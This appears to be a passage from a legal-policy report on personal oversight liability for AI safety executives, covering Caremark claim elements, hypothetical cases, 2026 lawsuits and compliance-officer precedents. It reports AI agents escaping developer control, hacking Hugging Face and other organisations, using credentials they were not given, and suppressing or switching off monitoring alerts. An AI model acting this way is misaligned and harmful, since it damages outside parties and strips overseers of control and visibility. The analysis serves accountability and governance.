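The American statutes are mainly about planning and disclosure. None of them forbids a company to release a model that could help to kill thousands of people, provided the company follows its framework and describes the danger honestly. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk is broader, but that too stops short of a fixed limit. Several other dangers fall wholly or largely outside the American rules:

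- Developers may use AI to build more powerful AI as fast as they like. SB 53 becomes relevant only if this creates one of the catastrophic risks it defines, such as a model escaping its developer's control.
- Mass manipulation of voters and widespread job losses are not catastrophic risks under these laws, however many people they affect. The EU code does ask signatories to assess harmful manipulation.
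- A chatbot that encourages one person to commit suicide causes far too little harm to meet the threshold. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm of this kind and other dangerous advice, so other laws may apply.
- The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include military use of a model.

Near misses are another gap in the reporting requirements. Under SB 53, an attack by an escaped model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. If the Hugging Face hack did neither, OpenAI had to report it to the state only if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which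 comes closer to meeting the deception test. A head of safety who learned of either incident would have good reason to tell the board, whether or not the company had to tell the state.

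## A claim against an AI safety executive, element by element

A plaintiff who sues a head of safety for poor oversight has to establish six things:

1. The defendant is an officer of a Delaware corporation.
2. The danger lay within that officer's area of responsibility.
3. The officer knew of a red flag, or knew that the company had no way of learning about such dangers and did not try to create one.
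4. The officer consciously failed to report the danger or act on it.
5. The company suffered a loss because of that failure.
6. Someone entitled to bring the company's claim brings it.

The claim fails if any of its six elements is missing. If a plaintiff had a 70% chance of establishing each element, and the elements were independent, the chance of establishing all six would be about 12%. The 70% figure is hypothetical, and the elements are not independent. For example, an executive's silence is evidence of bad faith but also makes it harder for stockholders to sue.

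### How strong each element is

It is often unclear whether a head of safety is an officer, because few developers give the post enough formal authority to settle the question. Stockholders can still inspect bylaws and board minutes after the 2025 amendments, and these should show whether the board created the post. They may not show an appointment that the chief executive made alone.

Area of responsibility is the easiest element to prove. A company hires a head of safety to watch for dangerous behaviour by its models, so that person can hardly argue that such behaviour falls outside the job. The argument is stronger when a model misbehaves during a test that the research or security department runs, because the head of safety can then say that a colleague was responsible.

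Plaintiffs sometimes pay little attention to this element. In August 2026 Phil Rosen, an Apple stockholder, sued fourteen of the company's current and former directors and officers, alleging that Apple had trained its AI on pirated books and other unlicensed material. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Bottini & Bottini, lists seven officers. One oversees AI data operations and another oversees legal compliance, so both have an obvious connection to the problem. The complaint also lists the head of retail and human resources, but the duties it describes for that officer have no obvious connection to the problem. Apple is a California corporation, so the McDonald's ruling does not govern the case, but a Delaware judge would want to know how the problem fell within each officer's area.

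Knowledge should be easier to prove against a head of safety than against almost anyone else at the company, because the safety team runs the tests and receives the incident reports. But a stockholder who has only board papers may never learn that a warning existed.

Government investigations can fill that gap. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese account of NBC's reporting, describes California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but made only 27 public. No court has tested those figures, but a stockholder could use them in a complaint without having seen any internal emails.

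A plaintiff would have a harder time showing that a head of safety had no way of learning about dangers. All the large developers test their models, so the plaintiff would usually have to argue that a particular kind of reporting was missing.

Conscious failure is the hardest element to prove. In the 2026 Boeing case, Zurn required red flags that create "a need to act so clear" that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty (quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). Safety findings are seldom that clear. Typically, a model did something worrying in a few trials out of many, and competent people can disagree about what that means. Most executives also respond in some way, and a genuine response defeats the claim even if it was inadequate.

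The company usually has no serious loss until it has to pay for an accident. A near miss that takes up a week of engineering time is not worth suing over. The plaintiff must also show that the officer's failure caused the loss. An officer who hid a failed test could argue that the chief executive would have released the model anyway. The plaintiff would then need evidence of how the chief executive had treated earlier warnings.

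The board, a new owner or a bankruptcy trustee can sue without showing demand futility, but stockholders usually have to show it. Stockholders also need a court that has jurisdiction over the executive, and Delaware's courts often don't.

The Apple case shows a way around Delaware's lack of jurisdiction. Rosen sued in a federal court in California, where Apple has its headquarters. He claimed that Apple's proxy statements, the documents a company sends its stockholders before they vote, broke federal rules, which allowed the court to hear his state-law claims too. But the federal proxy rules apply only to companies with registered shares, so stockholders of a private developer could not use them. They could still sue in a state court where the executive lives.

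### When outsiders bear the harm

The most serious objection to using oversight law for AI safety is that a dangerous model mainly harms people outside the company. Officers owe the duty of oversight to the company, and a derivative plaintiff can recover only what the company lost.

Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, had not sued by the end of September. Its chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. If OpenAI paid nothing, and nobody else made it pay, Hugging Face would bear most of the damage. OpenAI's stockholders would have little to recover beyond the cost of the investigation and any work the investigation delayed.

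*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 29 September that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI over the attack. LASST accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST does not claim to have been a victim. It wants a court to order OpenAI to keep its technology out of other people's computers. Such an order might make the company safer, but it would not by itself create a large loss for stockholders to recover from an officer.

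Harm to outsiders becomes the company's loss when the company has to pay for it. *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* (Berg, 2026) reports that a stockholder sued Meta's leaders in November 2026 for allegedly failing to protect young users, after the company agreed to a $17 billion settlement with state enforcers. The alleged harm was to teenagers, but the settlement was a loss to Meta itself. An Oklahoma pension fund makes a similar argument about privacy at Alphabet. *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general. An AI developer that paid compensation or a large European fine after an accident would also have suffered a loss of its own.

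Stockholders who sue before such a payment have a weak case. Newell wrote for the insurance broker Gallagher in August 2026 that the cost of defending lawsuits would probably not support a claim for breach of duty. He compared many of the year's suits over AI training data to "placeholders", because the huge liabilities the plaintiffs predict have not materialised.

In November 2026 Rosen also sued Alphabet's leaders, using share buybacks as another way to show that a company lost money (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). Alphabet spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025. Rosen argues that it overpaid because investors did not know about the legal risks in its AI models.

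The same argument could apply to safety. If a developer buys shares back from employees while the head of safety is hiding a failed test, the company may pay too much, even if the model never hurts anyone. The plaintiff would have to show how much hiding the test result had inflated the share price, which would be difficult for a listed company and harder for a private one.

Some harm will never cost the company money. Victims may not know that a model was involved, or each may lose too little to justify suing. A catastrophe can also cost more than the company is worth. If a model causes $500 billion of damage and its developer is worth $100 billion, the company can lose at most $100 billion, so an oversight claim would leave out at least four fifths of the harm. Oversight law therefore deals better with expensive accidents that the company can survive than with the disasters that safety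 teams worry about most.

An officer who knowingly makes the company break the law is not excused if the company profits from the danger. Rosen's lawyers make a related point against Apple, whose articles of incorporation authorise only "lawful" activities. But if the company has lost nothing, there may be little to recover. A court can make a disloyal fiduciary give up a personal gain, which might include a bonus for releasing a model on time, but that would be small compared with the harm.

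Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public's interests. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less, can sue to enforce that duty. An injured outsider could instead try to sue an executive personally for negligence. That would be an ordinary injury claim, so the outsider would not have to prove bad faith or a loss to the company.

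### Four invented cases

In this hypothetical, a Delaware AI developer's board has appointed its head of safety by resolution. The job covers testing models before release and tracking incidents afterwards. An accident then costs the company $80 million in settlements. The board's appointment makes the head of safety an officer, the danger falls within that officer's responsibilities, and the company has suffered a loss. The outcome therefore depends on what the head of safety knew and did, and on who sues.

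### Repeated unauthorised actions and no report

Over five months, testers send the head of safety eleven reports that the company's agents have used passwords nobody gave them. In two of the reports, the agents reached another company's computers. The head of safety marks every report as closed and tells no one. An agent then copies patient records from a hospital, and the company pays for the breach.

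This is the strongest of the four claims. The reports went straight to the defendant and described the same kind of conduct that later caused the loss. Closing them without any work suggests a decision to do nothing. The two break-ins may also have been illegal, which would satisfy judges who limit oversight claims to breaches of law. LASST's suit could test whether California's anti-hacking law applies when an AI agent, rather than a person, enters a computer without permission.

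The claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss if the company or a trustee brought it. Stockholders would probably fail at the demand stage, because the directors never heard of the reports.

If the head of safety had asked engineers to restrict the agents' access after each report and honestly believed the restrictions were working, the plaintiff would struggle to show bad faith. Keeping the matter from the chief executive would still have been a mistake, perhaps a grossly negligent one, and the company could sue for breach of the duty of care.

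### A warning that the chief executive overrules

The head of safety sends the chief executive a two-page memo explaining that a new model failed a test of whether it would help an attacker disable a power grid. The memo recommends delaying the release by a month. The chief executive thinks the test was unrealistic and lawfully releases the model the next day. A customer uses the model in an attack, and the company pays.

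The memorandum proves that the head of safety knew of the danger but also reported it to the person entitled to decide. A claim against the head of safety should therefore fail, whoever brings it. The claim against the chief executive is stronger, although an honest disagreement about the test would be a good defence.

But suppose a board committee asks the following week whether any tests are outstanding, and the head of safety answers that there are none. The same memorandum would show that the officer knew the answer was misleading. The chief executive's decision did not authorise anyone to deceive the board, so the claim would probably survive. The plaintiff would still have to show that the lie led to the loss, perhaps by proving that the committee would otherwise have withdrawn the model before the attack.

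### No incident reporting

The head of safety runs thorough tests before every release but in two years never sets up a way for staff or customers to report what goes wrong afterwards. Several customers email the sales department about the same dangerous fault, but the department does not know what to do with the messages, and the fault causes the accident.

No warning reached the head of safety, so the plaintiff needs an information-systems claim. Courts have usually required an utter failure to set up any system, so the defendant will point to the testing. The plaintiff will answer that tests before release cannot reveal accidents after it, and that the board had assigned the head of safety both to test before release and to monitor for accidents afterward. California's duty to report critical safety incidents strengthens that answer, because a company must learn of an incident to report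 it.

This is the closest of the four cases. The claim might survive a motion to dismiss if nobody else at the company collected reports either, because a head of safety would struggle to explain why such a basic part of the job went undone for two years. At trial, the plaintiff would have to prove the omission was deliberate, so an executive who was merely overworked should win.

The claim would probably fail at the start if the security department had kept an incident log and the head of safety had honestly relied on it. But an email from the head of safety saying it was safer to have no records would be close to an admission of bad faith.

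### An ambiguous test result

In 3 of 40 trials, a model gives partly useful instructions for making a toxin. One outside expert thinks a beginner could follow them, and another thinks the missing steps make them useless. The head of safety reads both opinions, accepts the second and approves the release with extra monitoring. A dated memorandum records both opinions and the reasons for the decision. A user later poisons several people, and the company pays.

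The head of safety was wrong, but the claim should fail. The officer looked into the warning, took advice and made an honest decision, which is what the business judgment rule protects. Because of the memorandum, the officer cannot argue that the danger was unknown to them. But it also records what the officer thought before anyone could know how things would turn out, which helps protect the officer from a judge's hindsight.

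The outcome would change if the file's history showed that the head of safety had written the conclusion before the tests began. The memorandum would then look like a pretext for releasing the model whatever the results were. The claim would also be much stronger if the company's safety framework counted any useful instructions as a failure, because the officer would have knowingly disregarded a rule instead of judging an ambiguous result.

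### Warnings and responses in 2026

Real incidents are less clear, and outsiders rarely know who inside the company received which warning. But the public record from 2026 shows what a red flag at an AI developer can look like.

OpenAI says that since the attack on Hugging Face it has isolated its tests better, restricted network access and increased monitoring. California's attorney general called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem.

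An oversight claim would depend more on how the incidents were handled than on how many there were. If staff investigated 80 incidents and changed something after each, the record would resemble the routine safety reports that failed to support a claim against Boeing's directors. If somebody had filed the reports away unread, the record would resemble the hypothetical case of the silent head of safety. California's allegations concern the company and do not establish what any particular officer knew.

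In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Business Today reports that Google disclosed a similar incident. An oversight claim depends on when the responsible officer learned of the breaches and how quickly that officer acted, and the dates of the breaches establish neither.

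An accident disclosed by one developer may also be a red flag for another developer's officers. Rosen's lawyers argue that it can be, treating lawsuits against other AI companies as "blazing red flags" for Apple's leaders. Under Zurn's approach in *Boeing*, a warning has to point to misconduct similar to what later harmed the company, so news of a rival's accident would probably be weak evidence by itself. It becomes stronger if the officer's own team finds that its tests have the same weakness. An officer would find it very hard to explain a second breach of the same kind at their own company.

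Australia's government received delayed notice of an incident involving the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Late notice does not in itself breach the duty of oversight, so a plaintiff would need to find out what caused the delay. Management may have had the facts and spent too long deciding what to disclose, or someone who knew about the incident may have kept it from management. The second explanation would be much more useful to a plaintiff suing an officer.

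In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported that month. From the outside, this looks like a sound response, because the company gave up a launch after testing exposed a danger. Minutes recording such a decision would help any officer who had recommended it, but they would also make a later release harder to defend if another model failed the same tests and nobody recorded why the company was treating it differently.

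### The suits stockholders have filed

Stockholders brought several suits over AI against executives in 2026, mostly about training data rather than dangerous models. An April suit accuses Adobe's leaders of knowingly letting the company train its AI on pirated books (The D&O Diary, 2026). In June, according to The D&O Diary, a stockholder made similar allegations against Microsoft's leaders and also accused them of concealing problems with its AI product, Copilot. Newell also mentions a suit against Nvidia's board and senior executives.

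Rosen filed the most recent of these, a complaint against Alphabet's leaders, in a federal court in California on 11 November. He alleges that Google built its AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices. He is suing ten directors and four officers, and the chief executive is in both groups. The other three officers are the chief financial officer, the president and chief investment officer, and the chief legal officer. Rijo reports that Rosen wants damages for the company, the return of executives' pay and changes to how the board oversees compliance. Alphabet had not responded by 29 November.

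| Company | Filed in 2026 | Individuals sued | Officers among them | State whose law sets their duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 24 April | 14 | Include the former chief executive and the chief financial officer | Delaware |
| Microsoft | 30 June | 14 | Yes | Washington |
| Apple | 14 August | 14 | Seven, including the chief executive and general counsel | California |
| Alphabet | 11 November | 13 | Four, including the chief executive and chief legal officer | Delaware |

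Neither the Apple nor the Alphabet complaint names a head of AI safety as a defendant. The lawyers chose officers who run the company, manage its money or handle its legal affairs, probably because they are easy to identify from public filings and have obvious authority over strategy. A head of safety would be a more natural target after an accident, but a plaintiff with only public information might still start with the chief executive.

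These complaints are also a poor guide to a safety case because they are only partly about oversight. Rosen mainly accuses Alphabet's leaders of adopting an unlawful strategy, which is a claim about what they did, and he adds that they ignored red flags. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the flags Rosen cites include a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and voice data. A company learns from a lawsuit only that somebody thinks it has broken the law, and most of the copyright cases were still undecided in August.

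The plaintiffs will also have trouble showing bad faith. Rosen's lawyers allege that Apple's leaders either knew their actions risked serious harm or were reckless in failing to see it. That kind of recklessness would not be enough for an oversight claim in Delaware. The complaints also appear to contain a factual error. In the Apple case, the lawyers attribute Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to a suit by music publishers, and Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) finds the same statement in the Alphabet complaint. Newell says the settlement was with a class of authors.

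A pending Delaware case about the gaming platform Roblox is closer to AI safety, though it concerns children's safety rather than AI. Stockholders accuse the company's directors and executives of insider trading and of failing to protect children who use the platform. *Roblox Brass Seek Exit From Insider Trading, Child Safety Suit* (Rutz, 2026) reports that the defendants asked the Court of Chancery in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that the board had consistently monitored safety risks. A ruling on that argument would show how the court treats warnings that a technology product is hurting its users.

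Even a large settlement may not mean that officers pay. In an earlier case, stockholders accused Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings about anticompetitive conduct. They settled for the company's promise to spend $500 million on compliance and oversight. In a 2025 order, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked how much Alphabet had already planned to spend over the next ten years, because the deal did not require an additional $500 million. She approved the settlement in September 2025 and awarded the stockholders' lawyers $37 million, less than half of what they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

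Investors may prefer to sue over what executives told them. *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* (Varona, 2026) reports that an investor filed a proposed class action in October 2026 alleging that Google had given a misleadingly positive picture of its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Investors in such a suit seek compensation for their own losses, so they do not need to ask the board first or show that anyone neglected a duty of oversight. A head of safety who assures investors that a model passed its tests could face such a claim even if they are not an officer under Delaware law.

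### What lawyers predict

Lawyers agree that oversight law could apply to AI, but no decided case shows how. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) called the question unanswered in May, while lawyers at Akerman think earlier cases provide a "blueprint", according to the summary of Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. Those cases show what a plaintiff must prove, but they give less guidance on whether a worrying test result counts as a red flag when nobody has broken the law.

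The D&O Diary expects suits over privacy, discrimination and injuries to follow the copyright suits, because almost any expensive lawsuit against a company can lead to one against its managers. It also warns that stockholders face "formidable defenses", including the demand requirement. Newell adds that private AI companies are becoming more exposed as they grow in value and acquire more stockholders. He works for a firm that sells insurance against these claims, so he has an interest in making the danger look serious, but his point about stockholder numbers is sound.

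Meson, a lawyer at an investment bank, goes further, calling a company's decision to build or deploy AI "a Caremark event" and arguing that directors and officers are personally exposed to liability before anyone switches the system on. The duty may well begin that early, but a claim isn't worth bringing until an officer has consciously neglected that duty and the company has lost money.

Meson is more persuasive about evidence. He cites the legal scholar Pierluigi Matera's view that AI does not change the standard of good faith, only the evidence of whether a manager met it. Directors do not have to understand how a model works, but they should be able to show how they tried to supervise its use. A head of safety will be expected to understand more of the technology, so a record of their reasoning behind difficult decisions matters even more.

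All these predictions are better supported as forecasts that new lawsuits will be filed than that plaintiffs will win them. A large settlement or fine is enough to give a stockholder a reason to sue, and AI developers are likely to face some. A head of safety may be more likely to be sued by a bankruptcy administrator, as Richardson was at Teligent, than by a stockholder.

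## Whether personal liability would make safety executives more effective

Supporters of personal liability think the threat of a lawsuit would make safety executives more effective by helping bad news reach the people who can act on it. Critics think it would drive good candidates away and lead the rest to protect themselves. No court case against an AI safety executive has tested either prediction, but some compliance and security chiefs have personally faced legal action over dangers in their departments. The cases of Thomas Haider, Joe Sullivan and Timothy Brown are among the best known. All three were regulatory or criminal cases brought by the government, not oversight suits.

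### The argument for liability

An officer who may later have to prove that they reported a danger has a reason to report it in writing. Gregory Brower, the compliance chief of the casino company Wynn Resorts, drew a similar lesson from the McDonald's decision in a February 2023 piece for the Washington Legal Foundation. He advised officers to take certain reports of misconduct, particularly those about executives, to senior management and the board.

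Liability could also help an officer reach the board. A head of safety who asks to speak to the directors may look disloyal to the chief executive, but one with a legal duty to report can say that the law requires it. The officer can't always say this, because when the release is lawful and the chief executive is honest, reporting to the chief executive usually satisfies the duty.

Supporters also want executives to face a penalty for staying silent. A warning can immediately delay a launch and anger the boss, while the accident it warns of may never happen. Suppose an executive sees a 10% chance that speaking up will cost them $2 million in unvested stock, for an expected loss of $200,000. If staying silent carries a 1% chance of paying $5 million in damages, the expected loss is $50,000. The chance of paying would have to exceed 4% for silence to cost more, and insurance would raise that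 threshold. These numbers are invented and leave out reputation, the strain of a lawsuit and the executive's own fear of the accident, but they suggest that a remote risk of damages would not change many decisions by itself.

### The argument against liability

The first objection to personal liability is that able people will refuse the job. *Uncharted Waters* (Schwartz and Jonas, 2023) welcomes the McDonald's ruling but acknowledges that officers with more responsibility are more vulnerable. A cautious candidate might therefore accept the job only if it came with less authority, which would make the company less safe.

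Those who do take the job may protect themselves without making anyone safer. A head of safety can overwhelm the board with routine findings, or avoid commissioning a test that might produce awkward results. Knowingly failing to look for a danger can be bad faith, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove why a test never took place. Bainbridge similarly worries that directors may take excessive precautions even though their risk of liability is probably low.

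The remaining objection is that a head of safety who had no power to stop a release may be the easiest person to blame for it. A chief executive who honestly considers a warning and overrules it has a good defence, and so does a head of safety who gave the warning clearly and in writing. But if the warning was vague or late, the chief executive can say that the safety department never explained the danger.

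### Haider and the outlets he left open

MoneyGram sends cash between people through a network of shops and other outlets. Fraudsters used some of those outlets to collect money from their victims. Haider was MoneyGram's chief compliance officer. He admitted the facts below in a settlement that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*.

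In April 2007 MoneyGram's fraud department gave Haider spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets. Over six months those outlets had accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada. Four of them, linked to one man, had drawn 150 fraud reports and cost customers more than $300,000. Haider had the authority to close outlets, but the sales department resisted and he left most of the 49 open. He also arranged the compliance programme so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally did not see the fraud department's figures.

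The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) first set Haider's penalty at $1 million in December 2014, according to Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*. Haider's lawyers argued that the Bank Secrecy Act, the federal law on money laundering, did not make individuals liable for a company's failures. Judge David Doty disagreed, Thomson Reuters reports, citing wording in the law that allows penalties against individuals. In May 2017 Haider settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) says this was apparently the largest penalty FinCEN had ever imposed on an individual.

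This case is the closest of the three to a red-flags claim, because Haider received detailed warnings about his own area and did little about them. It also shows how a commercial department can wear down a compliance chief. A credible threat of personal liability might have helped him resist the sales department, since "I could be fined for this" is hard to dismiss. But the law already allowed such a fine in 2007, and he still gave way. The government took ten years to collect the money, which is too slow to deter many people.

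FinCEN's acting director, Jamal El-Hindi, said holding Haider personally accountable "strengthens the compliance profession". He was defending his own agency's case and offered no evidence that other compliance chiefs had changed their behaviour. The case also gives little support to the objection about power, because Haider had the final say over closing the outlets.

### Sullivan and the hidden breach

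Uber hired Joe Sullivan as its chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a 2014 data breach at the company. Sullivan helped Uber respond to the investigation and testified under oath in November 2016. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had exploited the same weakness as in the 2014 breach and taken records of about 57 million users and drivers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*).

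Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they signed an agreement that falsely said they had taken no data. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the breach in 2017, Sullivan lied to him. Khosrowshahi found out, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023), but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The judge also ordered 200 hours of community service, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, and the Supreme Court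 refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

In the Ninth Circuit's opinion on appeal, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), Judge Margaret McKeown concluded that the jury must have found that Sullivan wilfully caused Uber to violate its duty to tell the FTC about the breach. She did not decide whether Sullivan had such a duty himself. An executive can therefore commit this crime by keeping the company silent, even if the law requires only the company to speak.

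Sullivan's case counts against the idea that liability keeps executives from staying silent. He had been a federal prosecutor in a unit that handled hacking cases, and the obstruction charge carried up to five years in prison. If that did not stop him, a distant risk of civil damages probably would not have either. His conviction may deter other security chiefs, but his own case cannot show whether it does.

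The case is more informative about power. Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, that the hackers had signed a contract. The jury rejected Sullivan's defence that other executives knew of the cover-up and were responsible, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Uber CSO sentenced to probation for data breach cover-up*. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick. One security specialist told SecurityWeek that his peers worried about pressure on Sullivan from others inside Uber. The concern is fair, but Sullivan also kept the breach from Uber's general counsel and lied to Khosrowshahi, so he was hardly a subordinate whose warnings were ignored.

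### Brown and the warnings he wrote down

SolarWinds makes software that companies use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it announced that it was the target of a long cyberattack, and its shares lost about 35% of their value by the end of the month. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and Timothy Brown, its chief information security officer, for fraud and failures of internal controls.

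The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) accuses Brown of knowing about weaknesses but failing to fix them or, at times, to "sufficiently raise them further". Some of the evidence came from his own presentations, including one from 2018 in which he wrote that the state of security left the company's critical assets "very vulnerable". The SEC argued that SolarWinds told investors about generic risks while its own staff were describing specific ones.

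The judge dismissed most of the case, including claims about the company's securities filings and disclosure controls (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). A narrow set of fraud claims over certain cybersecurity statements went forward against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC permanently dropped those claims on 20 November 2025. Brown paid no penalty but, under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), gave up any right to recover his legal costs from the government.

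Brown's case is the best evidence that liability can discourage written warnings. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that security leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments. A prudent security chief may describe a weakness in blander terms if a presentation admitting it can become evidence of fraud.

Brown was in danger, however, because what he wrote internally differed from what the company said in public. An honest internal warning is much less dangerous if the public statement agrees with it. In an oversight suit, the same presentation would probably have helped him. An AI safety executive can face both kinds of case, so a memorandum that helps defend against a stockholder suit could still help a regulator who thinks the company misled investors.

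Brown also had less power than his later title suggests. He was a vice president during the period in question, according to Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds*, yet he was the only individual the SEC sued.

### What surveys say about deterrence

In Splunk's *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), a worldwide survey of 650 security chiefs, 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents. Proofpoint (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 security chiefs at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 65% said their employer had taken steps to protect them from personal liability, according to BetaNews' *Human risk and Gen AI-driven data loss top CISO concerns*. Splunk and Proofpoint both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in how worried security chiefs appear.

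Some evidence suggests that liability encourages record-keeping. In Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, 60% of 100 respondents said they were documenting incidents clearly to reduce their legal risk. That could mean better information for the board or more defensive paperwork, and this figure doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether liability makes executives more likely to warn about incidents beforehand.

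The claim that liability drives away talent is plausible but unproven, because none of these figures shows that good candidates have turned down security jobs. Worry about liability may lead people to refuse a post, or only to ask for insurance and higher pay. Liability is also only one of several reasons to leave. In the Proofpoint survey, 66% also reported excessive expectations, and 63% had experienced or seen burnout in the past year. A proper test would compare applications, pay and length of service before and after Sullivan's conviction, ideally alongside the same data for similar executives whose legal risk had not changed.

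### How far the comparison carries to AI

Haider's case has no close equivalent under American AI safety laws, because the Bank Secrecy Act lets the government fine individuals, while the California, New York and Illinois statutes penalise only companies. The obstruction law used against Sullivan covers pending proceedings before any federal agency, so a head of safety could face the same charge for concealing from federal investigators that a model had escaped.

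The warnings in Haider's case were also clearer than most AI test results, because customers had reported losing money to fraud at particular outlets. Liability is less useful as an incentive when the evidence is ambiguous, so it would work better at getting executives to act on repeated real incidents than on a borderline test result before release.

Liability may deter candidates more in AI than in banking. A person trained in bank compliance has few other options that pay as well as the chief's job, while a safety researcher at an AI developer can usually stay a researcher, with good pay, interesting work and no officer's duty. Even a small legal risk could lead the best candidates to decline the executive post. This is an inference, but it is a reason to be more careful with personal liability in AI than the compliance cases alone would suggest.

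Haider failed to act on detailed warnings, Sullivan deceived people, and the case against Brown failed. These cases give some support for punishing concealment or deliberate inaction, which is roughly what Delaware's bad-faith rule does, but none for holding a head of safety personally liable for a careful judgment that turns out to be wrong.

### Other ways to get warnings heard

A company can guarantee its head of safety access to the board without the threat of personal liability. A board resolution could require the board to meet privately with the executive every quarter and let the executive call another meeting at any time. The resolution would directly provide the access that supporters hope liability will lead to, and it would not deter candidates for the job.

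Access is worth less if the chief executive can dismiss whoever uses it. The FTC's 2019 privacy order against Facebook addressed this by letting only a committee of independent directors remove the company's designated compliance officers. Schwartz and Jonas point out that the order also required compliance officers to make attestations about the privacy programme. An AI developer could voluntarily adopt the same protection against dismissal. It would have helped someone like Haider, who faced pressure from colleagues, more than someone like Sullivan, who chose to hide the problem.

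A contractual indemnity mainly addresses the recruitment objection. It matters even to a defendant who never pays a penalty, since Brown spent two years defending himself and could not recover his costs from the government. Delaware law limits indemnification in suits by the company, and an indemnity gives nobody a reason to speak up. But it can reassure honest candidates without protecting those who act in bad faith.

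The strictest alternative is a statute that makes a named manager responsible. Britain has done this for banks since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator can penalise one who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they are responsible for. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over his oversight of a supplier before a disastrous computer migration. He had not hidden anything, so the case would probably have failed under Delaware's bad-faith standard.

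A similar law for AI would make it clear before an accident who was responsible, and would prevent two departments from each leaving a danger to the other. Because it would also cover carelessness, it would give executives a stronger incentive than oversight law does, but it would also do more to deter candidates from taking the job. Its effect would depend heavily on whom it named. If it named the head of safety at a company where the chief executive decides on releases, it would penalise an adviser for someone else's decision. Naming the person who approves the release would avoid that, and would give that person a reason to ask the head of safety about problems.
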